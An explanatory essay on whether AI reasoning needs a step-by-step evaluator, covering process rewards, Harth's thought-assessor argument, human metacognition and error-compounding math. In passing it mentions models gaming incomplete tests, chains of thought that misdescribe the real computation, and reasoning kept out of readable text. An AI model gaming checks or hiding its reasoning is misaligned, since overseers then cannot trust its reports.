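# Does AI reasoning need an evaluator for each intermediate thought?

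## How language models reason in steps, and what could evaluate a step

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, solve hard problems by writing out intermediate work, called the chain of thought, before they give an answer. A person working through a long calculation writes each line and also judges whether it is good. A language model writes the lines too, but it is less clear whether it needs an evaluator, meaning anything that judges a step or a whole solution. The question is easy to misunderstand because "evaluator" can mean a teacher during training, a second program that runs alongside the model, or a signal within the model.

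### How a model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text, often a common word or part of a rare one. Given some text, the model computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for", where the model assigns a high probability to "all". A program picks that token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, which this time produces "the". The program can take the most probable token each time, or it can sample, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. With sampling, the same model can produce many different solutions to the same problem.

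This loop matters for reasoning because of how the network is built. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which information moves through a fixed stack of layers. One trip through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one token. A pass can do many calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence, where each operation waits for the result of the one before. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) puts an upper bound on that number for Google's Gemma 3 models. For the version with 27 billion parameters, the bound is 11,662 basic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

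A result that appears in the upper layers cannot reach the lower layers within the same pass, except as a token that enters at the bottom on the next pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a theoretical paper on what transformers can do without a chain of thought, describes how intermediate tokens carry information from one pass to the next, so that a model that writes a thousand tokens has processed the problem through a thousand passes in sequence. In theory, this makes the model much more powerful. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that an idealized transformer that may write *t* tokens can carry out any computation that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, completes in *t* steps.

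A riddle from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI capabilities and risks, shows what such a chain looks like. The riddle describes something that is dark as night in the morning, lives up high until it meets a grinder, and sits dry until it drowns. A system without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then made up a justification for each clue. A reasoning system went through the clues first. It listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, compared them with the clues and settled on the coffee bean. Once it had written "coffee beans", those words were part of the input for every later token. The same loop produced both the lines that propose an answer and the lines that assess one.

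A chain of thought can leave out or misdescribe the computation that led to the answer, so an evaluator that reads only the chain may not be judging what the network did. Researchers call the match between the text and the computation faithfulness. Some researchers have also proposed models that skip the text and feed the network's internal state back in as the next input. Such a model would still reason in stages, but there would be no sentences for an outsider to check.

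### Where a step begins and ends

A step is one unit of a chain of thought, such as a line of algebra or a paragraph, but the field has no agreed rule for where one step ends and the next begins. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on cutting chains of thought short to save computation, lists the main options. A researcher can treat every token or sentence as a step, split the text at some delimiter, have the model write special markers as it goes, or ask a language model to split the text afterwards. Most published work splits at every blank line, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which uses several models to look for defects in a chain. When a language model splits the text, the boundaries change if the request is repeated, and the model sometimes alters the text.

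Other researchers divide reasoning by meaning. *StepWiser* (2025), a paper on training models to judge steps, requires each chunk to serve a single purpose, so a new chunk starts when the text moves from solving for a variable to verifying the answer. *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of reasoning from evidence to explanation, uses the model's own step numbering if there is any and otherwise counts each inference as a step.

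Any statement about judging "every step" depends on how the researcher divides the reasoning into steps. Suppose a paragraph contains an arithmetic slip and, two sentences later, the correction. A researcher who treats each paragraph as a step has one sound step, while one who treats each sentence as a step has a flawed step and a later repair.

### Policy, reward and value

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does, without showing it the correct action each time. In the standard vocabulary, set out in *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), an agent in a given state takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. Training changes the policy so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. For a language model, the model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus all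 the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. *Thinking Machines* (2025), an article on mathematical reasoning in language models, notes that this state changes only when a token is added to the text, whereas a robot's surroundings can also change on their own. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or finished result, and a process reward is given for individual steps.

The value function takes the longer view. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on if it keeps following its policy. Where the only reward comes at the end, as in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026), a paper on estimating value at each token, the definition is short:

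V(s) = E[R | s]

Here *s* is the text so far, *R* is the final reward, and E is the average over all the ways the model might continue. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, V(s) is the probability that the model reaches a correct answer from this point. One can estimate it by stopping the model halfway, sampling 100 continuations (called rollouts), and counting how many end in the right answer. If 62 do, the estimated value of the partial solution is 0.62.

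A reward scores something that has happened, while a value forecasts the reward a particular model will go on to receive. The same half-finished proof may have a value of 0.9 for a strong model and 0.1 for a weak one that cannot continue it. If the value rises from 0.62 to 0.80 across a step, the step helped that model, but the rise alone doesn't show that the step is correct.

### Two meanings of a good step

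Take the problem: find the larger solution of x² − 5x + 6 = 0.

One possible next line multiplies both sides by 4, giving 4x² − 20x + 24 = 0. This step is valid but useless, because the new equation is no easier to solve. Another solution might continue with "(x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, so x = 3 is the only solution." That is false, because x = 2 also solves the equation, but the problem asks for the larger solution, so the final answer of 3 is still correct.

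A good step can mean one that is locally valid, in that it follows from what came before, whatever its effect on the final answer. It can also mean one that raises the chance of a correct answer. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) call these properties validity and utility, and treat them as independent, so neither guarantees the other. Definitions of both terms vary. Some researchers count a step as valid only if the earlier steps entail it, while others require only that it not contradict them. In mathematics, the usual test is whether the calculation is right. Utility can mean progress along a known solution or a higher chance of a correct answer. The second definition is popular because it requires only a known final answer and rollouts, with no human marking of individual steps.

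A step can be locally valid and still be wrong. Suppose the model factors the equation incorrectly as (x − 1)(x − 6) = 0 and then writes "so the larger solution is 6". An evaluator of validity should reject the factoring but accept the second line, because it follows from the first. An evaluator of value should give both lines low scores, unless the model tends to go back and correct such errors, in which case the value may hardly drop.

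Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish two further faults. A step is ungrounded if it contradicts the information in the question, for instance by using the wrong year for someone's death when the question gives the year. A step is incoherent if it relies on something that has not yet appeared, as in "next, we add 42 to 16" when no 42 has come up. Below, "verifier" means an evaluator of correctness, not of promise or usefulness.

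### Where an evaluator can sit

An evaluator may be used only in training. It might be a few lines of code that compare the final answer with an answer key, or a process reward model, which is a second model trained to score steps. The training procedure adjusts the model in response to the evaluator's scores for solutions or steps. The developer then releases the model without the evaluator, and any improvement from the scores remains in the model's weights.

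An evaluator can also work alongside the model while someone is using it. In the simplest arrangement, called best-of-N, the model writes N complete solutions, the evaluator scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This needs only one score per solution. Search is more complex and needs scores along the way, because the system uses the evaluator's scores for unfinished solutions to decide which to extend and which to drop.

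A third place for an evaluator is inside the reasoning model. The model may write its judgement in the chain of thought, in a line such as "wait, that can't be right", which it produces by the same loop as the rest of its text. The judgement may also exist only in the network's internal activity. A rough indicator of this kind is the model's uncertainty about how to continue, which researchers measure as entropy. Entropy is higher when the probabilities for the next token are spread over many candidates. Finding a signal that a researcher can read off the network does not establish that the network itself uses it to change course.

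Finally, an outside checker that follows fixed rules can do the judging. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof, written in a formal language, only if every inference in it obeys the rules of logic. It does not check the informal thinking that led to the proof. A test suite runs a finished program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. It judges only the program's behavior, and as Bista points out, a model can game incomplete tests. Either checker can supply rewards in training or run as a tool while the model works, so this place overlaps with the first two.

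### Three questions in one

The question in the title is really several questions, and people who appear to disagree about it may be answering different ones.

One design question is whether a single network can both propose thoughts and judge them, or whether a separate component has to do the judging. Steven Byrnes and Rafael Harth, two writers on AI, call the two parts of thinking the thought generator and the thought assessor. A system could perform both functions without having two components.

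Every step might need to be judged, or it might be enough to judge the finished solution or check the reasoning at a few points along the way.

A language model might need its steps judged only in training, and not while it reasons. Similarly, a student who has had every exercise marked for years may not need a marker during the exam. Whether the comparison holds for language models is an empirical question.

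The answers can differ, and real arrangements combine them in almost every way:

| Arrangement | Separate component? | Judges every step? | Works at run time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key rewards correct final answers in training | Yes | No | No |
| Second model scores each step in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second model ranks finished solutions | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Second model scores partial solutions and steers a search | Yes | Yes, if the search branches at every step | Yes |
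| Model rereads and corrects its own chain | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Proof assistant checks a formal proof | Yes | Yes, of the formal proof | In training, at run time or both |

The claim that AI reasoning needs an evaluator also has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, reasoning beyond a certain length is impossible without one. In the weak version, the same model without an evaluator makes more mistakes or has to write far more text to be equally reliable. Evidence for the weak version is much easier to find, but it does not show whether the strong version is true.

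## The argument that generating thoughts is not enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on the risks of AI, argued that the least and the most intelligent people have very similar brains, so AI should cross the gap between them quickly. Harth (2025) disagreed in *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*. He argued that thinking has two components, that language models have only one of them, and that improving one alone brings diminishing returns. The post is mainly a forecast, but it depends on a claim about evaluators.

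### The premises and the concessions

Harth starts with human thinking, which he divides into thought generation and thought assessment. Generation is the unconscious process that produces the ideas that pop into someone's head. Assessment is conscious and deliberate, as when a person considers an idea and slowly realizes that it is worse than it first seemed. He believes the brain has a distinct module for each.

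He then claims that language models have a thought generator but no specialized thought assessor. He thinks they went from below human level to above it at generation within a few years, so the early forecasts were roughly right about that component. Common tests mostly measure generation, so they don't reveal the missing assessor. On the last IQ test he remembers taking, he almost always either saw the answer immediately or never found it.

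The gap should show in what Harth calls sequential reasoning, where each step depends on the one before and nobody can guess the result in one go. He thinks fairly few tasks are like this, but they include hard research and the kind of scheming that people fear from advanced AI. If a generator doesn't judge its steps as it goes, one wrong step ruins every later step that depends on it.

Harth concedes that a generator alone can, in principle, do any sequential reasoning, since each step it writes becomes input for the next. That rules out the strong version of the claim that reasoning needs an evaluator. He also accepts that language models can assess thoughts to some extent, and leaves open whether they need a specialized part for it. He calls the foundation of his central claim shaky, and says he could not defend it properly in under 20,000 words. In *All of Rafael Harth's Comments + Replies*,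 he admits that he wants language models to matter less than they do, and worries that this clouds his judgment.

After these concessions, he still claims that a reasoner with no dedicated assessor will go wrong on long problems much more often than a person would.

### Seven cards in a circle

Harth's test case is a puzzle in which seven cards lie in a circle, each with a number on it. For each of four consecutive cards, the two neighbors show the same number. For each of the other three, the two neighbors show different numbers. The task is to name a sequence that fits.

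Number the cards 1 to 7 around the circle, with card 7 next to card 1. A natural first guess is to make every card the same, and the guesses after that come from repairing it:

| Guess | Cards with equal neighbors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0-0-0-0-0-0-0 | All seven | Fails |
| 0-0-0-0-0-0-1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 | Fails, one too many |
| 0-1-0-1-0-1-0 | 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 | Fails, one too many |
| 0-1-0-1-0-1-2 | 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Works |

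Checking the third guess shows why it fails and how to fix it. If cards 2 to 5 are to be the four with equal neighbors, card 6 is the problem, because its neighbors, cards 5 and 7, both show 0. Changing card 5 would spoil card 4, which sits between cards 3 and 5, so card 7 must change. It can't become 1, because card 1 would then have a 1 on each side. Any number other than 0 or 1 will work.

The same reasoning gives every solution. If cards 2 to 5 have equal neighbors, then cards 1, 3 and 5 share a number, *x*, and cards 2, 4 and 6 share a number, *y*. Card 7 has some number *z*. Card 6 has different neighbors only if *x* ≠ *z*, card 7 only if *x* ≠ *y*, and card 1 only if *y* ≠ *z*. Every solution is therefore *x-y-x-y-x-y-z* around the circle from some starting card, where *x*, *y* and *z* are all different.

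Harth notes that one can also solve the puzzle mechanically. One starts with seven different letters, A-B-C-D-E-F-G, and imposes the four equalities one at a time, replacing a letter each time. If cards 1 to 4 are the ones with equal neighbors, the result is A-B-A-B-A-F-B, which is the same pattern begun at a different card. This takes no guessing, and it needs no final check if each replacement is right. How much a reasoner needs an evaluator depends partly on whether it has a reliable procedure or is trying things out.

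Harth gave the puzzle to several models and showed the first attempt he got from each. In April 2023, GPT-4 repeated the question and gave a wrong answer with no working. After an update that June, it wrote out a chain of reasoning but still got the answer wrong. In other attempts the updated version was occasionally right, which the older version never was. DeepSeek's standard model wrote a very long chain, checking its conclusions and starting again when they failed. It reached the key idea several times but still submitted a wrong solution. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, solved the puzzle.

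The standard DeepSeek model's failure fits Harth's diagnosis best, since the model wrote down the right idea and then dropped it. R1's success counts against his diagnosis, because by his own description R1 has no separate assessor, and writing and rereading its own text was enough. One puzzle, with only an attempt or two per model, is too little evidence to show how often either result occurs. The puzzle also makes self-checking unusually easy, since looking at each of the seven cards once settles whether an answer is right.

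In its long chains, DeepSeek kept going back to double-check even things it had got right. Harth took this as a sign that the method would become much harder to sustain as arguments grew longer. A commenter on the post replied that nothing in R1's training encouraged short chains, and compared the model to a student who finishes a three-hour exam in one hour and may as well spend the other two rechecking. Penalizing length during training would test this explanation. If the commenter is right, the penalty should remove much of the rechecking with little loss of accuracy.

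### The resemblance to people who are not concentrating

The idea that language models lack an assessor is older than reasoning models. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Constantin (2019) describes reading the sample texts that OpenAI published with GPT-2, an early language model. They looked like ordinary news stories, fiction and student essays when she skimmed them, but stopped making sense when she concentrated. A report on newly found unicorns mentioned their distinctive horn and then called them four-horned. In a fantasy scene, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. Some of her acquaintances found nothing wrong even when she asked them to look for flaws.

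Constantin concluded that GPT-2 could pass for a person on autopilot. She linked this to economist Robin Hanson's claim that much human talk is "babbling", in which people string together words that usually go together. In his experience, most students get an exam question wrong when the right answer differs from the one these associations suggest. Constantin also caught herself on autopilot as a reader. She noticed the absurdities in a GPT-2 sample about Spanish history, which interested her, but none in a sample about video games, which did not.

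Harth considers this the central insight about language models. He compares them to a clever, knowledgeable person who says the first thing that comes to mind. He thinks this explains why GPT-2 could get the mood of a scene right but muddle its details, and why language models have more trouble with what they just wrote than with their training data.

Constantin's evidence is anecdote and introspection. She proposed testing whether people's ability to spot machine-written text correlates with the brain waves of focused attention, but did not report running the test. Her essay is mostly about readers who fail to notice errors, while Harth needs a claim about how thinkers produce and correct ideas. One commenter attributed GPT-2's mistakes to the lack of a unified model of the world. On that view, the extra horns come from poor generation. Later, larger language models with the same basic design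 stopped making this kind of mistake in short passages without an added assessor, which favors the commenter's explanation for these particular errors.

Harth relies heavily on the resemblance between language models and people who are not paying attention. When a commenter asked what evidence he had that the brain contains a specialized mechanism for criticizing earlier thoughts, he could offer only this resemblance, and he said it would be fair to reject the post on those grounds. He did not mean that attention is itself the assessor. He thought that a transformer's attention mechanism, which lets it draw on earlier text, may already be better than human attention.

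The comparison is also doubtful because language models learn from text that people wrote, and most writers judge their sentences before they publish them. A model that learns to predict such text is imitating the product of both generating and judging. Its training text contains much less of the judging itself, because writers delete most of their false starts.

### A signal that keeps or discards each thought

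Harth cites Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, for the claim that the brain generates and assesses thoughts by different processes. Byrnes (2023), in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, proposes that the brain does a form of actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which the actor proposes what to do and the critic learns from past rewards to judge whether each proposal is good.

Suppose the thought "I could open the window" comes to mind. Systems across the brain contribute to a single signal about that thought, which Byrnes calls its valence. If the valence is positive, the thought stays and grows stronger, and the person may get up and open the window. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and picks another, partly at random. Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming while things go well and otherwise turns in a random direction. He suspects that the valence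 signal evolved from a similar mechanism in worm-like ancestors 600 million years ago.

In reinforcement learning terms, valence is a mixture of reward and value. The reward part responds directly to events. When someone feels pain, for example, inborn circuits lower the valence of whatever they are doing. Valence can also depend on expected outcomes, as value does, so a hungry person finds the idea of walking to get candy appealing because of the candy, even if the walk is no fun.

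There is a good engineering reason to train the actor and the critic on separate signals. The actor should be trained to earn better scores, and the critic to score thoughts more accurately. If the actor's learning rule could also adjust the critic, the easiest way to raise scores would be to make the critic give every thought the highest score. This argument leaves open whether one network could perform both functions, as long as each learns from the right signal.

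### Why an appealing thought need not be a correct one

Byrnes gives the example of someone working on an equation who thinks of subtracting 3 from both sides, decides it won't work and looks for something else. The thought had negative valence, since the person dropped it, though it wasn't unpleasant.

Subtracting 3 from both sides is always valid, but the person rejected it because it didn't help solve the problem. In Lee and Hockenmaier's terms, valence is therefore closer to utility than to validity. Valence can also be positive for a false step, such as a wrong factorization that seems to finish the problem and is very appealing until someone notices the mistake.

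In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes calls the role of valence "fundamentally normative, not positive", meaning that it concerns what to do rather than what is true. A person in bed can imagine getting up and staying there equally well, and valence determines which one happens. Byrnes thinks valence also affects beliefs. *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs* connects it with the halo effect, the tendency to think well of everything about a person or thing one likes, and an evaluator with that bias would be a poor verifier.

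Valence can still help someone reason correctly. Suppose a person trying the seven-card puzzle thinks of using six 0s and a 1, and then thinks, "but card 7 would have equal neighbors too". If they want a right answer, the second thought makes the plan unattractive, and they discard it. Valence led them to discard the plan only because the thought generator had already produced the objection. On Byrnes's account, then, the generator does much of the work of a verifier.

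Harth's thought assessment and Byrnes's valence are hard to treat as the same thing. Harth describes a conscious, deliberate and slow process, whereas valence is a fast, automatic signal that acts on every thought, including idle ones. People can feel valence because a copy of the signal reaches the thought generator as a kind of sensation, but it works without deliberation.

Byrnes gives the example of mixed feelings about going to the gym. He says valence belongs to thoughts, so going to the gym has none of its own. The thought "I will keep my New Year's resolution" is appealing, while "I will go to the loud, cold, smelly gym" is not. Someone deciding whether to go has a series of such thoughts, each with its own valence, until one prevails. If deliberate assessment works like this, the generator and the valence signal carry it out together over time. A language model that lists objections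 to its own plan is doing the generator's part, but it may or may not have anything that functions as valence.

### How people monitor their own thinking

Psychologists have studied part of Harth's premise about people, namely how people judge their own reasoning as they go. *Meta-Reasoning* (2017), a review of this work by Rakefet Ackerman and Valerie Thompson, separates reasoning from the monitoring of it, a division close to Harth's. But people mostly experience this monitoring as feelings of certainty or uncertainty. They sense first whether a problem is solvable, then whether the first answer that comes to mind is right, and last how confident they are in their final answer. They use these feelings to decide whether to think longer, change strategy or give up.

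Thompson, Jamie Prowse Turner and Gordon Pennycook tested the middle stage in *Intuition, Reason, and Metacognition* (2011). Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, rated how right it felt, and then took as long as they liked to reconsider. When the first answer felt less right, they spent longer rethinking it and changed it more often. The feeling of rightness depended partly on how easily the answer had come. Ease is a weak guide to truth, so people can leave their worst mistakes unexamined when those mistakes come easily.

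In a well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. The check takes a few seconds, but most people who give the wrong answer don't do it. Wim De Neys, Sandrine Rossi and Olivier Houdé found in *Bats, Balls, and Substitution Sensitivity* (2013) that people who got the problem wrong were less confident than they were on a version where the intuitive answer is correct, so they had some doubt, but not enough to make them check.

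People sometimes accept a false statement without any sign of doubt, even when they know enough to reject it. In *From Words to Meaning* (1981), Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew that the story is about Noah. This gives experimental support to Constantin's observation about skimming.

Recordings of brain activity show a much faster kind of monitoring. In *A Neural System for Error Detection and Compensation* (1993), William Gehring and colleagues had people respond to letters on a screen as quickly as they could. When someone made a mistake, electrodes detected a sharp change in voltage over the front and middle of the head within about a tenth of a second. This signal, the error-related negativity, was stronger when the experimenters asked for accuracy over speed.

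The brain can respond to a mistake that the person doesn't notice. In a 2001 study, Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues asked participants to look away from a light that appeared on a screen. Participants sometimes glanced at the light without realizing it. The brain's early error signal was about as strong for these errors as for the ones they noticed, and only a later signal was clearly stronger when they noticed. Some later experiments found a difference in the early signal too, but in either case, the brain can register an error before the person consciously assesses anything.

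Neuroscientists disagree about what produces the early signal, and their disagreement resembles the one about AI. Clay Holroyd and Michael Coles, in *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing* (2002), proposed that a critic in the brain detects when events turn out worse than expected and sends a learning signal, which would fit Byrnes's account well. Nick Yeung, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen, in *The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (2004), argued that the brain may not need a dedicated error detector. After a hasty mistake, the correct response continues to build up and competes with the wrong one, and the brain can respond to that competition. In their computer simulation, this was enough to reproduce the main findings. If they are right, one useful kind of assessment is a by-product of generation. However, all these experiments used simple, rapid responses, and a wrong inference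 in a proof may not trigger the same signal.

People, then, seem to have quick, unreliable signals that cover much of what they think and do, and a slow, deliberate kind of checking that they use only some of the time. The quick signals often trigger the slow checking. Harth is right that monitoring differs from producing ideas. But people don't apply the conscious assessment he describes to every thought, so they are not an example of a reasoner that deliberately evaluates each step.

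People also make plenty of mistakes. One commenter told Harth that people can take only a few reasoning steps in their heads before making one, which is why they use paper, whiteboards and colleagues. Harth agreed, but thought it made little difference. If someone works on a problem for a month and reliably catches their mistakes, each one wastes a little time and barely affects the result. Much of that reliability comes from paper and colleagues, so part of what checks a person's reasoning is outside the brain.

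### Special machinery or a learned skill

Suppose people have something like a thought assessor. It matters for AI whether it had to evolve as a specialized mechanism or whether a general learning system can learn it.

Several commenters thought the second more likely. One pointed out that the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that does much of its learning, looks fairly uniform, and argued that any special architecture for assessment is probably minimal. On this view, human intelligence comes mainly from running a general learning method on a large brain, helped by tools and cooperation. Harth agreed that this was a crux. He believes the brain has a great deal of specialized architecture for assessing thoughts, and said that if it didn't, he probably wouldn't expect assessment to be so difficult for AI.

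The commenter cited Byrnes to support the claim that the cortex is uniform, while Harth cites him to support separate processes, and both have a point. According to Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns during an animal's life, and a steering subsystem. In the valence posts, inborn circuits provide a negative signal for pain and a positive one for eating when hungry. The steering subsystem is therefore specialized largely for what an animal needs. It contains nothing resembling an inborn checker of arguments, and people presumably learn to check arguments with the same general machinery they use for everything else.

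The Asterisk article also describes its author's 2016 proposal that evolution gave different parts of the cortex their own highly specific training objectives. Such a brain could be uniform in structure and still specialized in function. The AI equivalent would be an ordinary network trained on a different signal, which is far easier to build than a new kind of network.

Another commenter asked why transformers, which already handle language, vision and games, shouldn't be able to assess thoughts too. Harth answered that he thinks the brain uses two very different algorithms, but that he had not tried to prove this in the post. He thought his account deserved some credit for explaining why language models were not yet superhuman, though probably not enough to convince anyone. That credit is limited, because he was explaining things he already knew, and the lack of a world model or of enough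 training would explain many of the same failures.

A third commenter found the thought generator more impressive than the evaluator, and saw no reason why training could not produce an evaluator too. Developers can sample many chains of thought and reinforce the ways of breaking down a problem that more often lead to correct answers. Harth replied that people are bad at guessing what is hard for a machine. They used to expect AI to be good at logic and poor at humor and intuition, and language models turned out closer to the reverse. He suspects that people think conscious processes are easy because they can observe themselves doing them. His reply is a fair warning about relying on intuition, but it doesn't show that evaluating thoughts in particular is hard.

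Some commenters were willing to accept the diagnosis but doubted that it would matter for long. They argued that if the lack of a thought assessor is what keeps AI companies from reaching human-level AI, the companies will put their best people and billions of dollars into building one. Harth objected that this assumes a problem can be solved quickly once it is identified. He pointed out that the transformer arrived 61 years after AI research began in 1956, and asked when the count should start for the assessor, though he did not mean that it would take another 61 years. The reply was that the transformer had appeared about as soon as computers were powerful enough to make it useful, so the long wait was for hardware.

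The argument about delay also assumes that nobody has built an assessor yet. Process reward models may already count as one, depending on what Harth's assessor is supposed to do, but he is vague about that in his post.

### Learning while thinking

One commenter suggested that assessing thoughts might be the wrong thing to focus on. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while it reasons. Only its activations, the temporary values it computes from the text so far, change. A person who works on a problem for a year develops new concepts and habits, but a model with fixed weights has only its notes. The commenter asked what good it does to assess thoughts if the model is so limited in changing them, and added that reasoning models do well at sequential reasoning once they have learned the necessary concepts.

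Harth had raised the same limitation in his post. He thought that changing activations alone was probably not enough for a model to form and absorb new concepts, and that doing so would require it to keep a very large amount of text in context. But he considered this a detail, and thought the deeper difficulty was making progress when little or nothing confirms that a step was right.

A different commenter saw only practical barriers to updating a model as it reasons, not technical ones. Training is expensive, and companies prefer a model whose behavior doesn't change with what customers tell it. The commenter gave Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which went wrong soon after its public release on Twitter, as a cautionary example. The skeptic of thought assessment answered that a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, trains only about 1.5% to 7% as many parameters as the full model has and needs thousands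 to millions of tokens, compared with trillions for training a model from scratch.

A model that learned while thinking would still need an evaluator. If it updated its weights after every chain of thought, it would have to tell which chains were worth learning and which had gone wrong. Otherwise it would learn its mistakes as thoroughly as its discoveries, and carry those mistakes into the next problem.

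## How errors build up along a chain, and how often checking pays

Harth's claim that one wrong step ruins every later step that depends on it has a well-known mathematical counterpart. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented it at a debate at New York University in March 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". "Autoregressive" is the technical term for writing token by token. LeCun supposed that every new token has the same probability, *e*, of leaving the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

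P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

The formula also applies to steps. If 1% of steps are wrong, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time and a chain of 1,000 steps only 0.004% of the time. In posts reproduced on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepted that training can reduce *e* but thought that only a non-autoregressive model could avoid the problem.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that each one is fatal, and that the model never corrects them. LeCun's slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether training might pull a model back toward the truth. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive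 Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but considers it an open question whether the assumptions hold, particularly for verifier-guided systems.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to calculate how long a chain can get before its success rate falls to a chosen level *s*. If *p* is the accuracy per step, the length is ln(s)/ln(p). At 99% accuracy, success falls to one half after about 69 steps, and at 99.9% after about 693. This gain of 0.9 percentage points makes the chain ten times as long, so anything that removes most of the remaining errors is very useful.

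### Adding an evaluator

Suppose an evaluator checks each step as the model writes it, catching a share *d* of the bad steps and wrongly rejecting a share *f* of the good ones. After each rejection, the model samples a new version of the step until the evaluator accepts one.

A single draw yields a bad step that gets through with probability e(1 − d), and a good step that gets through with probability (1 − e)(1 − f). Rejected steps drop out, so the remaining error rate is the bad share of what gets through:

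e′ = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

With e = 1%, d = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the numerator is 0.001 and the denominator is 0.9415. The remaining error rate is about 0.11%, so a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about 35% of the time, up from 0.004%. The model has to generate only about 6% more steps, not counting the computation needed for checking.

An evaluator lowers the error rate only if it rejects bad steps more often than good ones. If it rejects a fraction d of bad steps and a fraction f of good ones, it multiplies the odds that a step is bad by (1 − d)/(1 − f), so rejecting 95% of both leaves the error rate unchanged. Even then, an evaluator of fixed quality only postpones the decline in the success rate as the chain gets longer. With the evaluator in the example, the success rate at 10,000 steps is about 0.002%.

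### How often to check

Checking every step may be wasteful if most steps are right. To see when, suppose each check is perfect and the model writes *L* steps between checks. If a check finds an error, the model discards and rewrites those *L* steps.

If each step independently has probability *e* of containing an error, a stretch of *L* steps is free of errors with probability (1 − *e*)^*L*, so the model needs 1/(1 − *e*)^*L* attempts on average to produce one. With a 1% error rate and a single check at the end of 1,000 steps, that comes to about 23,000 attempts, or 23 million steps.

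The best interval depends on what a check costs. Suppose first that it costs as much as writing one step, however many steps it covers. Each attempt then costs L + 1, and the work per finished step is

(L + 1) / [L(1 − e)^L]

Setting the derivative to zero gives *L*(*L* + 1) = 1/(−ln(1 − e)), so the best *L* is close to √(1/e). The best interval is between nine and ten steps at e = 1% and about 31 steps at e = 0.1%, so better models need fewer checks.

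If the check instead takes one step's work for every step it covers, each attempt takes 2L steps' work, and the work per finished step is 2/(1 − e)^L. This grows with L, so checking every step takes the least work. The table shows the work per finished step for both cases at e = 1%, where 1 is the work of writing the chain once without checks.

| Steps between checks | Check has a fixed cost | Cost grows with length covered |
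|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | About 23,000 | About 46,000 |

Running a short test on a program takes about the same work whether the programmer has added one line or ten, but a person or a second model that reads the reasoning has more work when it is longer. Many checks involve both a fixed amount of work to set up and an additional amount for each line. If each of those equals one step's work, the best interval is seven steps. The values in the table are fairly flat near the best interval, so a system that checks somewhat too often or too rarely loses little, while one that waits until the end of a long chain loses almost everything.

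Waiting until the end to check is even worse when the check is imperfect. Suppose the evaluator from before, with d = 0.9 and f = 0.05, judges only complete chains of 1,000 steps. Only about 0.04% of the chains it accepts are correct, because so few were correct to begin with that the wrong ones it misses far outnumber the right ones it accepts. When the same evaluator checked every step, 35% of chains were correct. This comparison understates how well a final check works for problems such as the seven-card puzzle, whose answers are easy to check without reading the reasoning.

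### Repairing an error later

In these calculations an error either gets caught at a check or ruins the chain. People often notice a mistake much later and go back, and reasoning models write lines that appear to do the same. Suppose a chain that is on course goes wrong with probability *e* at each step, and a chain that has gone wrong recovers with probability *r* at each step. In the long run, departures and returns must balance. If *x* is the share of chains on course, then xe = (1 − x)r, and so

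x = r/(r + e)

With *e* = 1% and *r* = 5%, the share of chains on course settles at 83%, however long the chains become. Even if recovery is only as likely as error, the share settles at half. When *r* is zero, the model reduces to LeCun's formula, so his conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that errors are never repaired.

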